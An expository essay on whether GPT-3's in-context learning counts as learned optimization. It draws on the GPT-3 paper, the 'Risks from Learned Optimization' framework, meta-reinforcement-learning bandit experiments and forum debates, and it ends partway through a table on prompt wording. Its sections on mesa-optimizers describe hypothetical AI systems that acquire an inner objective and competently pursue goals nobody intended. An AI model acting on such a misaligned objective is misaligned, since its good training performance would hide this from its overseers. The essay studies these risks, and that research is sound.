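# GPT-3's in-context learning as evidence of learned optimization

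## What GPT-3 did, and what "learned optimization" means

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task by using examples or instructions in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. It drew wide attention in May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). The paper showed that GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, add numbers and clean up garbled words after a few worked examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

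A year earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had asked what would follow if training produced a model that itself runs an optimization process, perhaps with an objective nobody chose. They mostly had reinforcement learning (training by reward) in mind. Some readers of the GPT-3 results applied the idea to GPT-3, because a model that learns from its prompt looks like a model with a second learner inside it. Researchers have disputed that inference ever since.

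### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.7 of a word in GPT-3. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training penalizes the model based on the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The usual penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is zero if the probability was 1 and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand.

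Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the training program works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The full set of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. OpenAI used a refinement of this rule called Adam and trained on 300 billion tokens, in batches that grew to 3.2 million tokens each, for roughly a hundred thousand steps. Most of the text came from web pages, and the rest came from books and Wikipedia. The loss measures how well the model predicts each next token and weights all tokens equally, so nothing in the procedure singles out translation or arithmetic as a task.

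GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One run of the network from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The network first turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers. The lists then pass through 96 layers, each of which updates them in two steps. An attention step lets each position draw on information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. To produce longer text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

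A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt, activations depend on the prompt and are computed afresh for each new one. Examples of a task in a prompt can therefore change only the activations. If GPT-3 learns anything from those examples, the activations must hold what it has learned, and it is lost when a new prompt begins. The amount it can learn this way is also limited, because GPT-3 could read at most 2,048 tokens at once.

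### What the examples changed

Before GPT-3, the standard way to adapt a language model to a task was to fine-tune it, which meant further training that updated its weights by gradient descent on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only a written instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The team also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million weights, to see how size affected performance.

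In a test that has become the standard illustration of in-context learning, the GPT-3 researchers took 10,000 common English words, inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, and asked for the original word. For example, "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" should yield "succession". GPT-3 got 8.3 percent right with no examples, 45.4 percent with one and 67.2 percent with a hundred. The smallest model got 0.1 percent with a hundred examples. When the researchers plotted accuracy against the number of examples, the curves rose more steeply for larger models. They called these plots "in-context learning curves" and stressed that the learning involved no gradient steps.

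Accuracy on arithmetic depended on model size in a similar way. Brown and colleagues tested ten kinds of problem, with 2,000 random instances of each, and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows the percentage correct they reported for two-digit addition, next to the results for symbol removal.

| Weights in the model | Addition, no example | Addition, one example | Addition, 50 examples | Symbol removal, 100 examples |
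|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| 350 million | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.10 | 0.28 |
| 760 million | 0.70 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 2.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.85 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.18 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.10 | 12.1 | 8.90 | 6.61 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.54 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 67.2 |

Addition accuracy rises mostly in the last two rows. Even with 50 examples, GPT-3's accuracy fell quickly on harder problems, from 80.2 percent on three-digit addition to about 25 percent on four digits and 9 to 10 percent on five. To check for memorized answers, the researchers searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a sign of real calculation, but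 there is still dispute about what the arithmetic scores show.

In the table, GPT-3 added correctly three times in four without seeing any examples, and the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion weights did better with one example than with fifty. These results don't fit well with the simple explanation that models learn from examples and learn more from more examples.

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up. It scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with a few dozen. The last score was impressive for a model that had not been trained on the dataset, and it beat the best fine-tuned system working under the same restriction, which had reached 60.5. But the examples added only about seven points. A small gain is to be expected, because the trivia questions in the prompt don't contain the answer to the next one. The facts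 have to come from the weights, and the examples can at most show what sort of answer is expected. On WebQuestions, a similar dataset, the examples helped much more, raising GPT-3's score from 14.4 percent to 41.5. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had met in training. A large gain from examples can therefore mean that the format was unfamiliar, and not necessarily that the skill was.

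Examples could also lower GPT-3's score. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent with no example, 72.5 with one, and 86.4 with several. The prompt with no example used a different layout, so the first score is not strictly comparable with the others. The researchers guessed that the models needed several examples to "recognize the pattern".

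The invented-word task comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by learning something new. The prompt defined a made-up word and asked for a sentence using it. When the prompt said that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it produced the past tense "screeghed". The researchers wrote the first answer as an example and published all five that GPT-3 then generated. Five unscored sentences are weak evidence, but GPT-3 is very unlikely to have learned the words' meanings in training, because the words were invented for the test.

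GPT-3 also failed at some tasks even with many examples in the prompt. When asked to restore words that had been spelled backwards, it got 0.44 percent right after a hundred demonstrations, slightly worse than after one. Part of the reason may be that it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, a handicap that also applies to symbol removal. It also did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. GPT-3 therefore does not pick up every rule that a person would grasp from the same examples.

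### Two loops and a footnote

Brown and colleagues described this as meta-learning, an older idea in machine learning in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The slow training is the outer loop, and the fast adaptation is the inner loop. In GPT-3, the outer loop is ordinary pre-training, in which gradient descent updates the weights. The inner loop, which they call "in-context learning", runs in the activations during the forward pass, with the weights fixed.

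Ordinary text contains something like a curriculum of tasks, though nobody designed one for GPT-3. A single document may hold a column of sums or a list of words with their translations, and a model that infers the pattern from the first few entries will predict the rest better. Pre-training on enough text can therefore favour weights that adapt within a document, even though the loss has no term for adaptation. The names of the loops are not quite settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats prompting with examples as metalearning in which the weights do not change, but it calls the pretrained model the inner loop and describes the examples as guiding the outer loop.

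"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the terms "meta-learning" and "learning curve" but leaves open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognizes a pattern it saw in training. According to a footnote in the introduction, the terms are "intended to remain agnostic" on that question. "Meta-learning" covers both cases and describes only one loop nested inside another. Citing the paper as having shown that GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt is therefore a mistake, though the two terms sound like that claim.

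"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" returns to this point in its limitations section, which lists as an uncertainty whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in training. The paper describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains the same kind of demonstrations as the test. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. GPT-3's place on the spectrum may differ from task to task. It must have learned translation in pre-training, since no prompt of that length could teach a language. According to the paper, tasks with scrambled or invented words seem especially likely to be learned from scratch. The paper adds that it is not clear which things humans learn from scratch.

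"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" makes a bolder claim about the scrambled words in its results section, where it says that "the model really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". It gives two reasons: GPT-3 could rarely do the tasks without examples, and such artificial exercises seldom appear on the web, though the paper adds that the second could not be confirmed with certainty. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the scores alone don't show whether a model that fails without examples lacks the skill or has it but cannot tell from the instruction that it should use it.

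### Optimizers inside models

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches the set of possible weights for those with low loss. A planning program that compares possible plans and picks the best also qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by a person and not by the cap. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results don't prove that it is one. The definition has critics, but it gave "learned optimization" its meaning.

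The other terms come from applying the definition to both the training process and the model it produces. The base optimizer is the training process, in practice some form of gradient descent, and it optimizes the base objective, which for GPT-3 is the next-token loss. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below" chosen as the opposite of "meta". Its mesa-objective is whatever criterion it uses to select among its own possible outputs. Programmers write down the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whichever one training found that worked well enough. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "mesa-optimizer" for the network itself, if it runs an optimization process, and warns against picturing a small agent inside it.

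Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to agree with the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of getting the base objective to agree with what the programmers want. "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates a failure of inner alignment with a system that is rewarded for reaching doors, in training mazes where every door happens to be red. The system might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would score the same in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to seek red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The same fault could be dangerous in a powerful system, because it would pursue the wrong objective competently and its good performance in training would have given no warning.

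None of this would matter if gradient descent never produced optimizers, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of why it might. Suppose the world presents N kinds of situation, each calling for a different policy. Training has a total budget P of optimization power, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the space of candidates. Building a model that can apply x bits of its own search to each situation costs f(x) out of that budget, and training spreads the remainder over all N situations. The power applied to any one situation is then:

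(P − f(x))/N + x

An extra bit of internal search is worth having as long as training uses fewer than N bits to produce it. More varied situations therefore favour a model that does its own optimizing more strongly, and internet text is very varied. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and also describes pressures against learned optimization. Search takes computing time, so limiting the time a model has for each output favours ready-made rules of thumb. The paper expects training to produce rules of thumb when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, as they did with many systems at the time.

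Both papers discuss RL², a system that OpenAI and Berkeley researchers published in 2016. They used reinforcement learning to train a network across many environments until it could adapt to a new one while acting in it, without retraining. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that this kind of research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of anything that existed at the time. A year later, Brown and colleagues named RL² as the system most similar in structure to their own method. A later paper on how language, minds and neural networks combine parts into wholes, *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), treats "mesa-optimization" as another name for the in-context algorithm in a network's activations.

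A learning procedure in the activations, an inner learner for short, would not necessarily be an optimizer under the 2019 definition. It could tally which answers went with which inputs and extrapolate from the tally. That would be a modest form of learning, but it would not meet the definition because it would not compare candidates against an objective. Few-shot scores cannot show whether GPT-3 meets the definition, because they measure behaviour and the definition concerns mechanism. Brown and colleagues remarked, for instance, that solving anagrams requires "some search", since one jumble of letters can fit several words. GPT-3 solved about 40 percent of the easier ones, but that score does not show whether it tried out candidates.

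Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, was no more certain. When the host of the podcast AXRP asked him in February 2021 how often the networks that people train are mesa-optimizers, he said "I have no idea" and guessed that most were not. He explained that his definition requires knowing whether a model searches, and nobody could yet look inside one to check. He thought a language model might search by coming up with several possible continuations and evaluating them. But he described GPT-3's users as able to "locate specific tasks" with prompts, which sounds much more like recognition than learning.

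Together, the two papers raise two questions that neither answers. When GPT-3's predictions improve with more examples in its prompt, do its activations carry out a learning procedure? If so, does that procedure search for whatever scores high on an objective represented inside the model?

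## The view that GPT-3 had learned a learning algorithm

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on statistics and machine learning, thought the GPT-3 results settled the first question. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern argued that scale and variety of text had given GPT-3 the ability to learn new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. Brown and colleagues had left open whether the model learned tasks or recognized them, a caution Gwern thought unnecessary.

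The essay's account of the mechanism is brief. GPT-3's attention layers serve as "fast weights" that have "learned to learn". Fast weights are numbers that do the work of weights but change while the network runs. To see how attention could supply them, take one attention step. Each earlier position in the prompt provides two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the current position provides a third list, the query q. The step compares q with every key and returns a blend of the values, in which the best-matching keys count most. Leave out the function that turns the match scores into proportions (the softmax), and the output is:

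v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The bracket on the right is a grid of numbers that multiplies q, just as a layer of ordinary weights multiplies its input. But these numbers come from the prompt, and each further example adds terms to them. GPT-3 keeps the softmax, so the match is only approximate. Still, the formula helps explain how a network with fixed weights could contain something that changes the way weights do in training. It doesn't show that the added terms improve anything, which would depend on training.

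Gwern argues that GPT-3 learned a learning algorithm because, with enough varied data, a general method takes up less of a network's capacity than memorization. A large network holds many rival partial solutions, and those that only memorize are the quickest to learn. A network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so memorization works better at first. But internet text contains far more sums than that, and at some point the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them. *The Scaling Hypothesis* then applies the same argument to whole tasks. If tasks vary a little from one document to the next, a separate routine for each takes too much space, and a generic procedure that adapts within the document gives a lower loss for its size. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, was apparently too small for this or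 had not trained for long enough.

This view is a conjecture, as Gwern says. Some evidence from outside language supports it. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game solved those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. OpenAI trained the network for its robot hand, Dactyl, on millions of random variations of the simulated physics. The network learned to probe the hand at the start of each run and store what it found in its activations. GPT-3's arithmetic scores are less encouraging, because a network that had acquired a general method of addition should not get most three-digit sums right and most four-digit ones wrong. Gwern may be right to blame tokenization for much of GPT-3's trouble with numbers, but in that case the scores can't count as evidence for a general method either.

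### Recurrent networks that learn with frozen weights

Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to deliberately build networks with an inner learner. Their standard test was the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player has a fixed number of pulls to spread across several arms, each with unknown odds of paying out. The player has to balance trying new arms to learn their odds against pulling the best arm found so far to win money. If the odds change with every new game, a fixed preference for one arm doesn't help, so the player has to learn during the game.

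In *RL²* (2016), which both the 2019 and 2020 papers later singled out, Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network on such games. A recurrent network passes a set of activations, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. This one also received its last action and the resulting reward as input. According to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights change only once every K rounds with the same problem, while the hidden state carries over from round to round. Training maximizes the total reward over all K rounds. Because early exploration improves later rounds, the network learns to explore without anyone writing a rule for it. Duan and colleagues found that on new problems it performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms that had been proved optimal or nearly optimal. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational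 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), completely successful training produces a free-standing learning algorithm that mimics the Bayes-optimal policy with no further change to the weights. That policy is the one with the highest average reward given the range of problems it may meet.

The fullest set of experiments came from DeepMind in the same month. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, began with two arms that each paid 1 or nothing, with odds drawn at random between 0 and 1 for every game. A small recurrent network of 48 units played 20,000 games of 100 pulls. Its inputs were its last action, the last reward and the number of the pull, and the researchers wiped its hidden state between games. They then set the learning rate to zero and gave it 300 new games. They scored it by regret, the average winnings it lost by not always pulling the better arm:

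R = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the arm chosen at pull t. The frozen network had lower regret than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, and somewhat higher regret than Gittins indices, the optimal method for this game. The team did 100 training runs with randomly chosen settings, picked the best five using half of the test games, and averaged their scores on the other half. When they removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance, so the improvement within a game came from feedback that the network held in its activations.

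It needn't have held very much. For two independent arms, the only relevant history is four counts, the wins and losses on each. If an arm has won s times in n pulls, and all odds were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it wins next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A good player needs those two estimates, how uncertain each one is, and the number of pulls left. Updating the estimates from past pulls is learning by any ordinary standard, though it is very different from what most people imagine a second optimizer inside a network to be.

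Later experiments in the paper make the network look more impressive, because the learning procedure it had acquired fitted the games it trained on. In one, a target arm was worth 5 and nine other arms were worth 1. An eleventh arm gave a reward between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. The network pulled the eleventh arm first, giving up some immediate reward, and then pulled the target every time. Over five pulls, that strategy earns 20.55 on average, while searching the ten arms one at a time would earn 11. The specialization also made networks worse at other games. Those trained on pairs of arms whose chances of reward always added up to 1 did worse when the arms were independent, because they had learned to treat a loss on one arm as a sign that the other was more likely to give a reward.

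Another game changed the odds partway through, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Here a learner should discount old results faster when the odds are unstable. Wang and colleagues measured this by fitting a textbook learning rule to the network's choices:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the estimated value of an arm, r is the latest reward, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one result shifts the estimate. The best fit needed different values of α for different blocks of episodes, with higher values where the odds changed quickly. The training algorithm's learning rate was zero throughout, so α must describe something in the activations. Adding a term for random lapses improved the fit, and the researchers concluded that the network was not running exactly this rule.

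### The test for planning

The two-step task bears more directly on the 2019 definition of an optimizer than the other experiments do, because neuroscientists designed it to distinguish planning from habit. The player chooses between two actions. The first leads to room A three times in four and otherwise to room B, and the second does the reverse. One room gives a reward nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, and the better room changes from episode to episode. Suppose the player takes the first action, happens to land in room B, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which only keeps a running value for each action, will tend to repeat the first action because a reward followed it. A model-based learner, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, will switch to the second because it is more likely to lead back to room B.

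The network switched, and its choices fitted the model-based pattern perfectly, although the algorithm that had trained it was model-free. Wang and colleagues found the effect surprising and took it as further proof that the learned procedure can differ sharply from the one that produced it. They also warned that the pattern is open to other interpretations, and one is easy to construct. The odds of reaching each room never changed, in training or in the test, so a network could have learned a fixed rule such as "after a reward in room B, take the second action, and after no reward there, take the first". Together with the matching rule for room A, this gives the same choices as planning, without looking ahead. The test does show that the network had a better procedure than keeping a running value for each action, but it can't show that the network compared possible futures.

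### Scholl's post

In 2018 the DeepMind group published a second paper, proposing that the brain works in the same way. In this account, the dopamine system is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that slowly trains the prefrontal cortex. This training produces a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, which runs in the cortex's patterns of activity. The paper gave three conditions for such a second algorithm to emerge: the system must have memory, reinforcement learning must shape the weights that govern the memory, and the training tasks must form a related series. Matthew Botvinick, who led the work, said "You can't stop it" (quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*), meaning that he thought the outcome close to inevitable under those conditions.

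That claim is stronger than his group's own results support. In the hardest task of the 2016 paper, the network had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. After one trial, successful networks always chose correctly, even with pictures they had not seen in training. But only 43 percent of training runs with the best settings reached that level, and only 26 percent did with a simpler network. The three conditions evidently make an inner learner possible and useful, but training can still fail to find one.

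Adam Scholl, who said he worked in neither machine learning nor AI safety, brought the result to a forum of alignment researchers in August 2020. His post summarized an interview with Botvinick and the 2018 paper, stressing that the network went on improving after its weights were fixed and that its effective learning rate had come to differ greatly from that of the algorithm that trained it. Scholl called this "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and took it as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce such systems. He found this alarming, though he acknowledged that if human brains routinely contain mesa-optimizers, it is odd that their inner and outer objectives don't diverge disastrously more often.

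Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 paper had introduced the term "mesa-optimization", rejected the example. He replied that the result was not new and was hardly evidence about mesa-optimization, because it concerned the network's behaviour rather than its internal structure. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected more broadly that any good player of such games has to depend on what it has seen. Scholl later added a note to the post recording that both disagreed. He defended the claim by pointing to the two-step task, because evaluating actions by looking ahead sounded to him like a description of search. The claim therefore rests entirely on the two-step experiment, which the researchers who ran it had warned against reading too simply.

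Nevan Wichers and Gwern also disagreed about how sophisticated the learned procedure was. Wichers suggested that the network might follow a crude rule, such as usually picking whichever picture had given the highest reward in the last ten steps. Gwern answered that simply following the winner is a poor strategy, and that researchers in the field think these networks learn to track the statistics that an ideal Bayesian player would need. The bandit scores support Gwern's view, since a crude rule would be unlikely to beat Thompson sampling, although tracking statistics well is not the same as search.

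### If the bandit player counts, why not GPT-3?

In July 2020, a forum writer called orthonormal had already argued in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 resembled a stage of development, and that further stages might need only more scale, not new ideas. The explicit link between GPT-3 and the reinforcement-learning results came in the comments on Scholl's post. Daniel Kokotajlo was astonished that learning could continue with frozen weights, and thought this was a sign that mesa-optimization would be hard to avoid. Gwern replied that the same thing was already familiar from Dactyl and GPT-3.

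Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based his post "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control" (18 August 2020) on that reply. He argued that people took continued improvement with frozen weights as a sign of an inner optimizer in a bandit player, but hardly anyone drew the same conclusion about GPT-3, which also improves with frozen weights as it reads more examples. In his view, people should either count the improvement as evidence in both cases or identify a relevant difference between them.

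Demski called it "completely spurious" to contrast an inner learner in GPT-3 that merely continues patterns with one in a bandit player that pursues a goal. He saw no reason why an inner learner in a reinforcement-learning system should be more or less agentic than one in a text predictor. Perhaps the contrast is appealing because text prediction sounds harmless. Demski has a point that the evidence is of the same kind in both cases, but the outer objective might still affect what kind of inner learner develops, and his post doesn't argue at length that it doesn't. A bandit player is rewarded during training for the results of its actions, whereas GPT-3 was scored on predicting existing text, which its predictions could not alter. An appendix that Gwern later added to *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that language models can be agents even without an inner learner, because a model trained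 to predict human writing learns to imitate people who plan and pursue aims, and a good enough imitation of an agent is an agent.

A second possible difference is that GPT-3 was trained without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't meet the conditions in the 2018 paper. This probably matters little, because Wang and colleagues based their design on work that Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2001, which used no rewards. Hochreiter's recurrent network predicted the outputs of a mathematical function, and at every step it received the correct answer to the previous step. After training on many functions from one family, it could learn a new one with its weights held constant. Ordinary text prediction has the same setup, though nobody planned it, because the model reads the correct token after each prediction and before making the next. Text also provides a series of related tasks, if documents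 count as tasks.

Hubinger agreed with Demski on this. He commented on the post that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers", and that he had long thought so. This is compatible with his reply to Scholl, because a task can favour a kind of mechanism even if no one has observed that mechanism in a network.

In the discussion, Gwern and Hubinger also gave reasons why training would build a second learning algorithm inside the model. Gwern argued that it would be more efficient. A training algorithm that has to work on any task is slow, and the procedure it builds can be fast because it handles only one family of tasks. Dactyl's network, for example, adapts to a new hand far more quickly than the algorithm that trained it could, but would be useless at a video game. Hubinger argued that the training algorithm can change the weights only after the model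 has acted, so if a good action depends on information that arrives during the task, the model must do that learning itself.

Another commenter objected that a programmer can update the weights after every observation, and that an inner learner would probably emerge even then. The commenter thought the more likely reason it would emerge was that activations can jump straight to a new set of counts, while gradient descent changes weights only in small steps. Hubinger gave the example of language modelling, where a model has to learn from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. The commenter agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense, but not that it requires an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model could also do this by recognizing the writer's aim, so the example supports the view less strongly than it first appears to.

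### Memory and rereading

The most technical objection concerns memory, the first of the three conditions. A recurrent network stores what it has learned during a game in a hidden state that it carries forward. GPT-3 has no such state and processes the whole text afresh for every token. If an inner learner keeps its knowledge in activations that persist, GPT-3 would seem to have nowhere to store it.

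Demski replied that GPT-3 reconstructs from the text, at every step, what it has learned, and that if it can do so much this way, its lack of memory should hardly count against it. Gwern explained that a recurrent network computes its new state from the old state and the latest input. Since the old state was computed from earlier inputs in the same way, the current state is a function of all the inputs so far, usually one that loses some information. A large enough network that sees all the inputs can compute that function directly, doing "vertically", through its layers, what a recurrent network does "horizontally", through time. Gwern added that a GPT able to read only one token could not learn in context at all, just as a recurrent network couldn't without its hidden state.

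One reader produced a counterexample. A player must announce a number y and then a number z such that f(z) = y, where f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and z must stay unpredictable to an opponent until it is announced. A recurrent network with access to random bits can pick z at random, announce f(z), and keep z in its hidden state until the next move. A network that can read only the public record has y, but would have to reverse f to recover z. The counterexample works, but the reader soon found that writing the random bits into the text the network reads makes the two designs equal in this respect, and conceded the point.

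Two differences between GPT-3 and a recurrent network remained. One commenter observed that a recurrent network controls its own memory, whereas GPT-3 doesn't control the prompt it rereads. Gwern mentioned the other difference, depth, in passing. Over 100 pulls, a recurrent network can revise its state 100 times, each revision building on the last. GPT-3 has 96 layers for every token it predicts, however long the prompt. This hardly matters for the bandit games, because counts of wins and losses are sums, and an attention step can add up contributions from the whole prompt at once. It would matter for a learning procedure with a long series of steps that each depend on the previous result. The lack of recurrence therefore limits what sort of inner learner GPT-3 could contain and how many steps that learner could take, but it doesn't rule one out.

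### How far Demski moved

Demski opened his post by calling the emergence of learning algorithms "significant evidence" that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems, and suggestive evidence that misaligned inner objectives would soon be a practical problem. He later added a correction that reduced this to "only a small amount of evidence". In the comments he admitted that he had not read the DeepMind paper closely enough to see what the tasks were, and that he should have expected something as unimpressive as bandit problems.

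Even so, thinking the question through had moved him significantly towards expecting inner alignment problems to be frequent, where before he had treated them as something like a black swan. He now saw a continuum from systems that have simply learned a task to systems that have learned how to learn, and he saw no reason why larger models should stop moving along it. A system near the first end behaves much as its training data would suggest. The closer a system is to the other end, the less its training data constrains it, and the more room it has to competently pursue something nobody intended.

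Demski committed himself to very little about where GPT-3 falls on that continuum. His post considers two further ways to deny the parity. One is that a good enough model of changing data, such as the weather, will look like a learner without containing one. The other is that GPT-3 merely locates tasks it already knows. He thought there was a real distinction between a general-purpose learning algorithm and a very good predictive model, and wanted to keep the word "mesa-learner" for the first, but he was not sure which description fitted GPT-3. He also wrote that he had "no idea" whether the bandit players themselves had passed the test.

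## The view that the prompt selects a task the model already knows

The idea that GPT-3 only locates tasks, which Demski left open, came from *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a blog post published in late May 2020 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post argued that the examples in a few-shot prompt mostly tell GPT-3 which of its existing skills to use. Nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and ran a Tumblr bot on it. The writer thought that even much smaller models than GPT-3 already knew a great deal, and a model that already knows how to do something has little to learn from a page of examples.

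### The flat curve and the fiftieth sum

SuperGLUE is a benchmark that averages scores on eight tests of language understanding. Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3's average score against the number of examples per task, from 0 to 32, and wrote that it "steadily improves". On the same plot, nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first example and then "a pretty flat line", which looked like poor evidence that the model learns as it reads.

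How flat the line looks depends on what it is compared with. The OpenAI team also tested two versions of BERT, an older and far smaller model, one of which had trained on about half a million extra examples from related datasets. The gap between the two versions was roughly as large as the gap between GPT-3 with one example and GPT-3 with eight, so the later examples did help. But the shape of the curve still fits nostalgebraist's reading. A few examples are enough to make clear what a task is, so selection would produce a steep rise followed by a long plateau. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) repeats the measurement on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and finds the steepest rise between no examples and four, with an overall trend very similar to GPT-3's. A model that learns quickly from its prompt could produce the same curve, so the curve alone can't show which explanation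 is right.

The post's better argument is about arithmetic. Brown and colleagues put fifty solved problems before each test question, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine. By that point, the only other rules that fit the examples are strange ones, such as ordinary addition except that "52" means 37. A model trained on a lot of normal arithmetic should already treat such rules as unlikely.

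On this account, GPT-3 might have learned real arithmetic from its training text, in which case the examples teach it nothing about adding. Or it might be able to work out the rules of any formal system from examples, including made-up arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else. It might also do some of both. The second ability would be astonishing in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that OpenAI believed in it. nostalgebraist thought it more likely that OpenAI had in mind a split between "knowing how to do it", which the model learns in training, and "knowing we are doing it right now", which is all the prompt provides.

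The two-digit addition scores fit this view well, since going from one example to fifty barely improved them. The invented-word test fits less well, because the words' meanings could only come from the prompt. nostalgebraist found that test more remarkable than most of the others and was baffled that OpenAI had not run it on a larger sample and computed a score.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, writing that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had "caused a lot of confusion" and that some further evidence had since come in against that framing. The review retracted other points. Nostalgebraist now considered the complaint that the model didn't deserve the name GPT-3 inane, and the remark that this was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020 "just wrong". The post had also presented the claim that large transformers are fundamentally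 like small ones as an established consensus. Nostalgebraist still believed the claim, but admitted having had too little reason for such confidence. Finally, the post had assumed that OpenAI used few-shot prompts only to reveal the model's properties, when the company expected people to use language models that way.

### Prompts with no examples

If examples only identify the task, a clear enough prompt with no examples should work just as well. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* with French-to-English translation, a skill that even OpenAI thought must come from pre-training.

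They used Babbage and Curie, two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, which they took to have 6.7 and 13 billion weights. One of their prompts, the "simple colon", put "French:" and the sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. Another introduced the sentence as a French phrase, then described a masterful translator who "flawlessly translates" it. The BLEU scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

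| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording, scores published in 2020 | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's wording, scores published in 2020 | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's wording, scores published in 2020 | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's wording, rerun in 2021 | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's wording, rerun in 2021 | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's wording, rerun in 2021 | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
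| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

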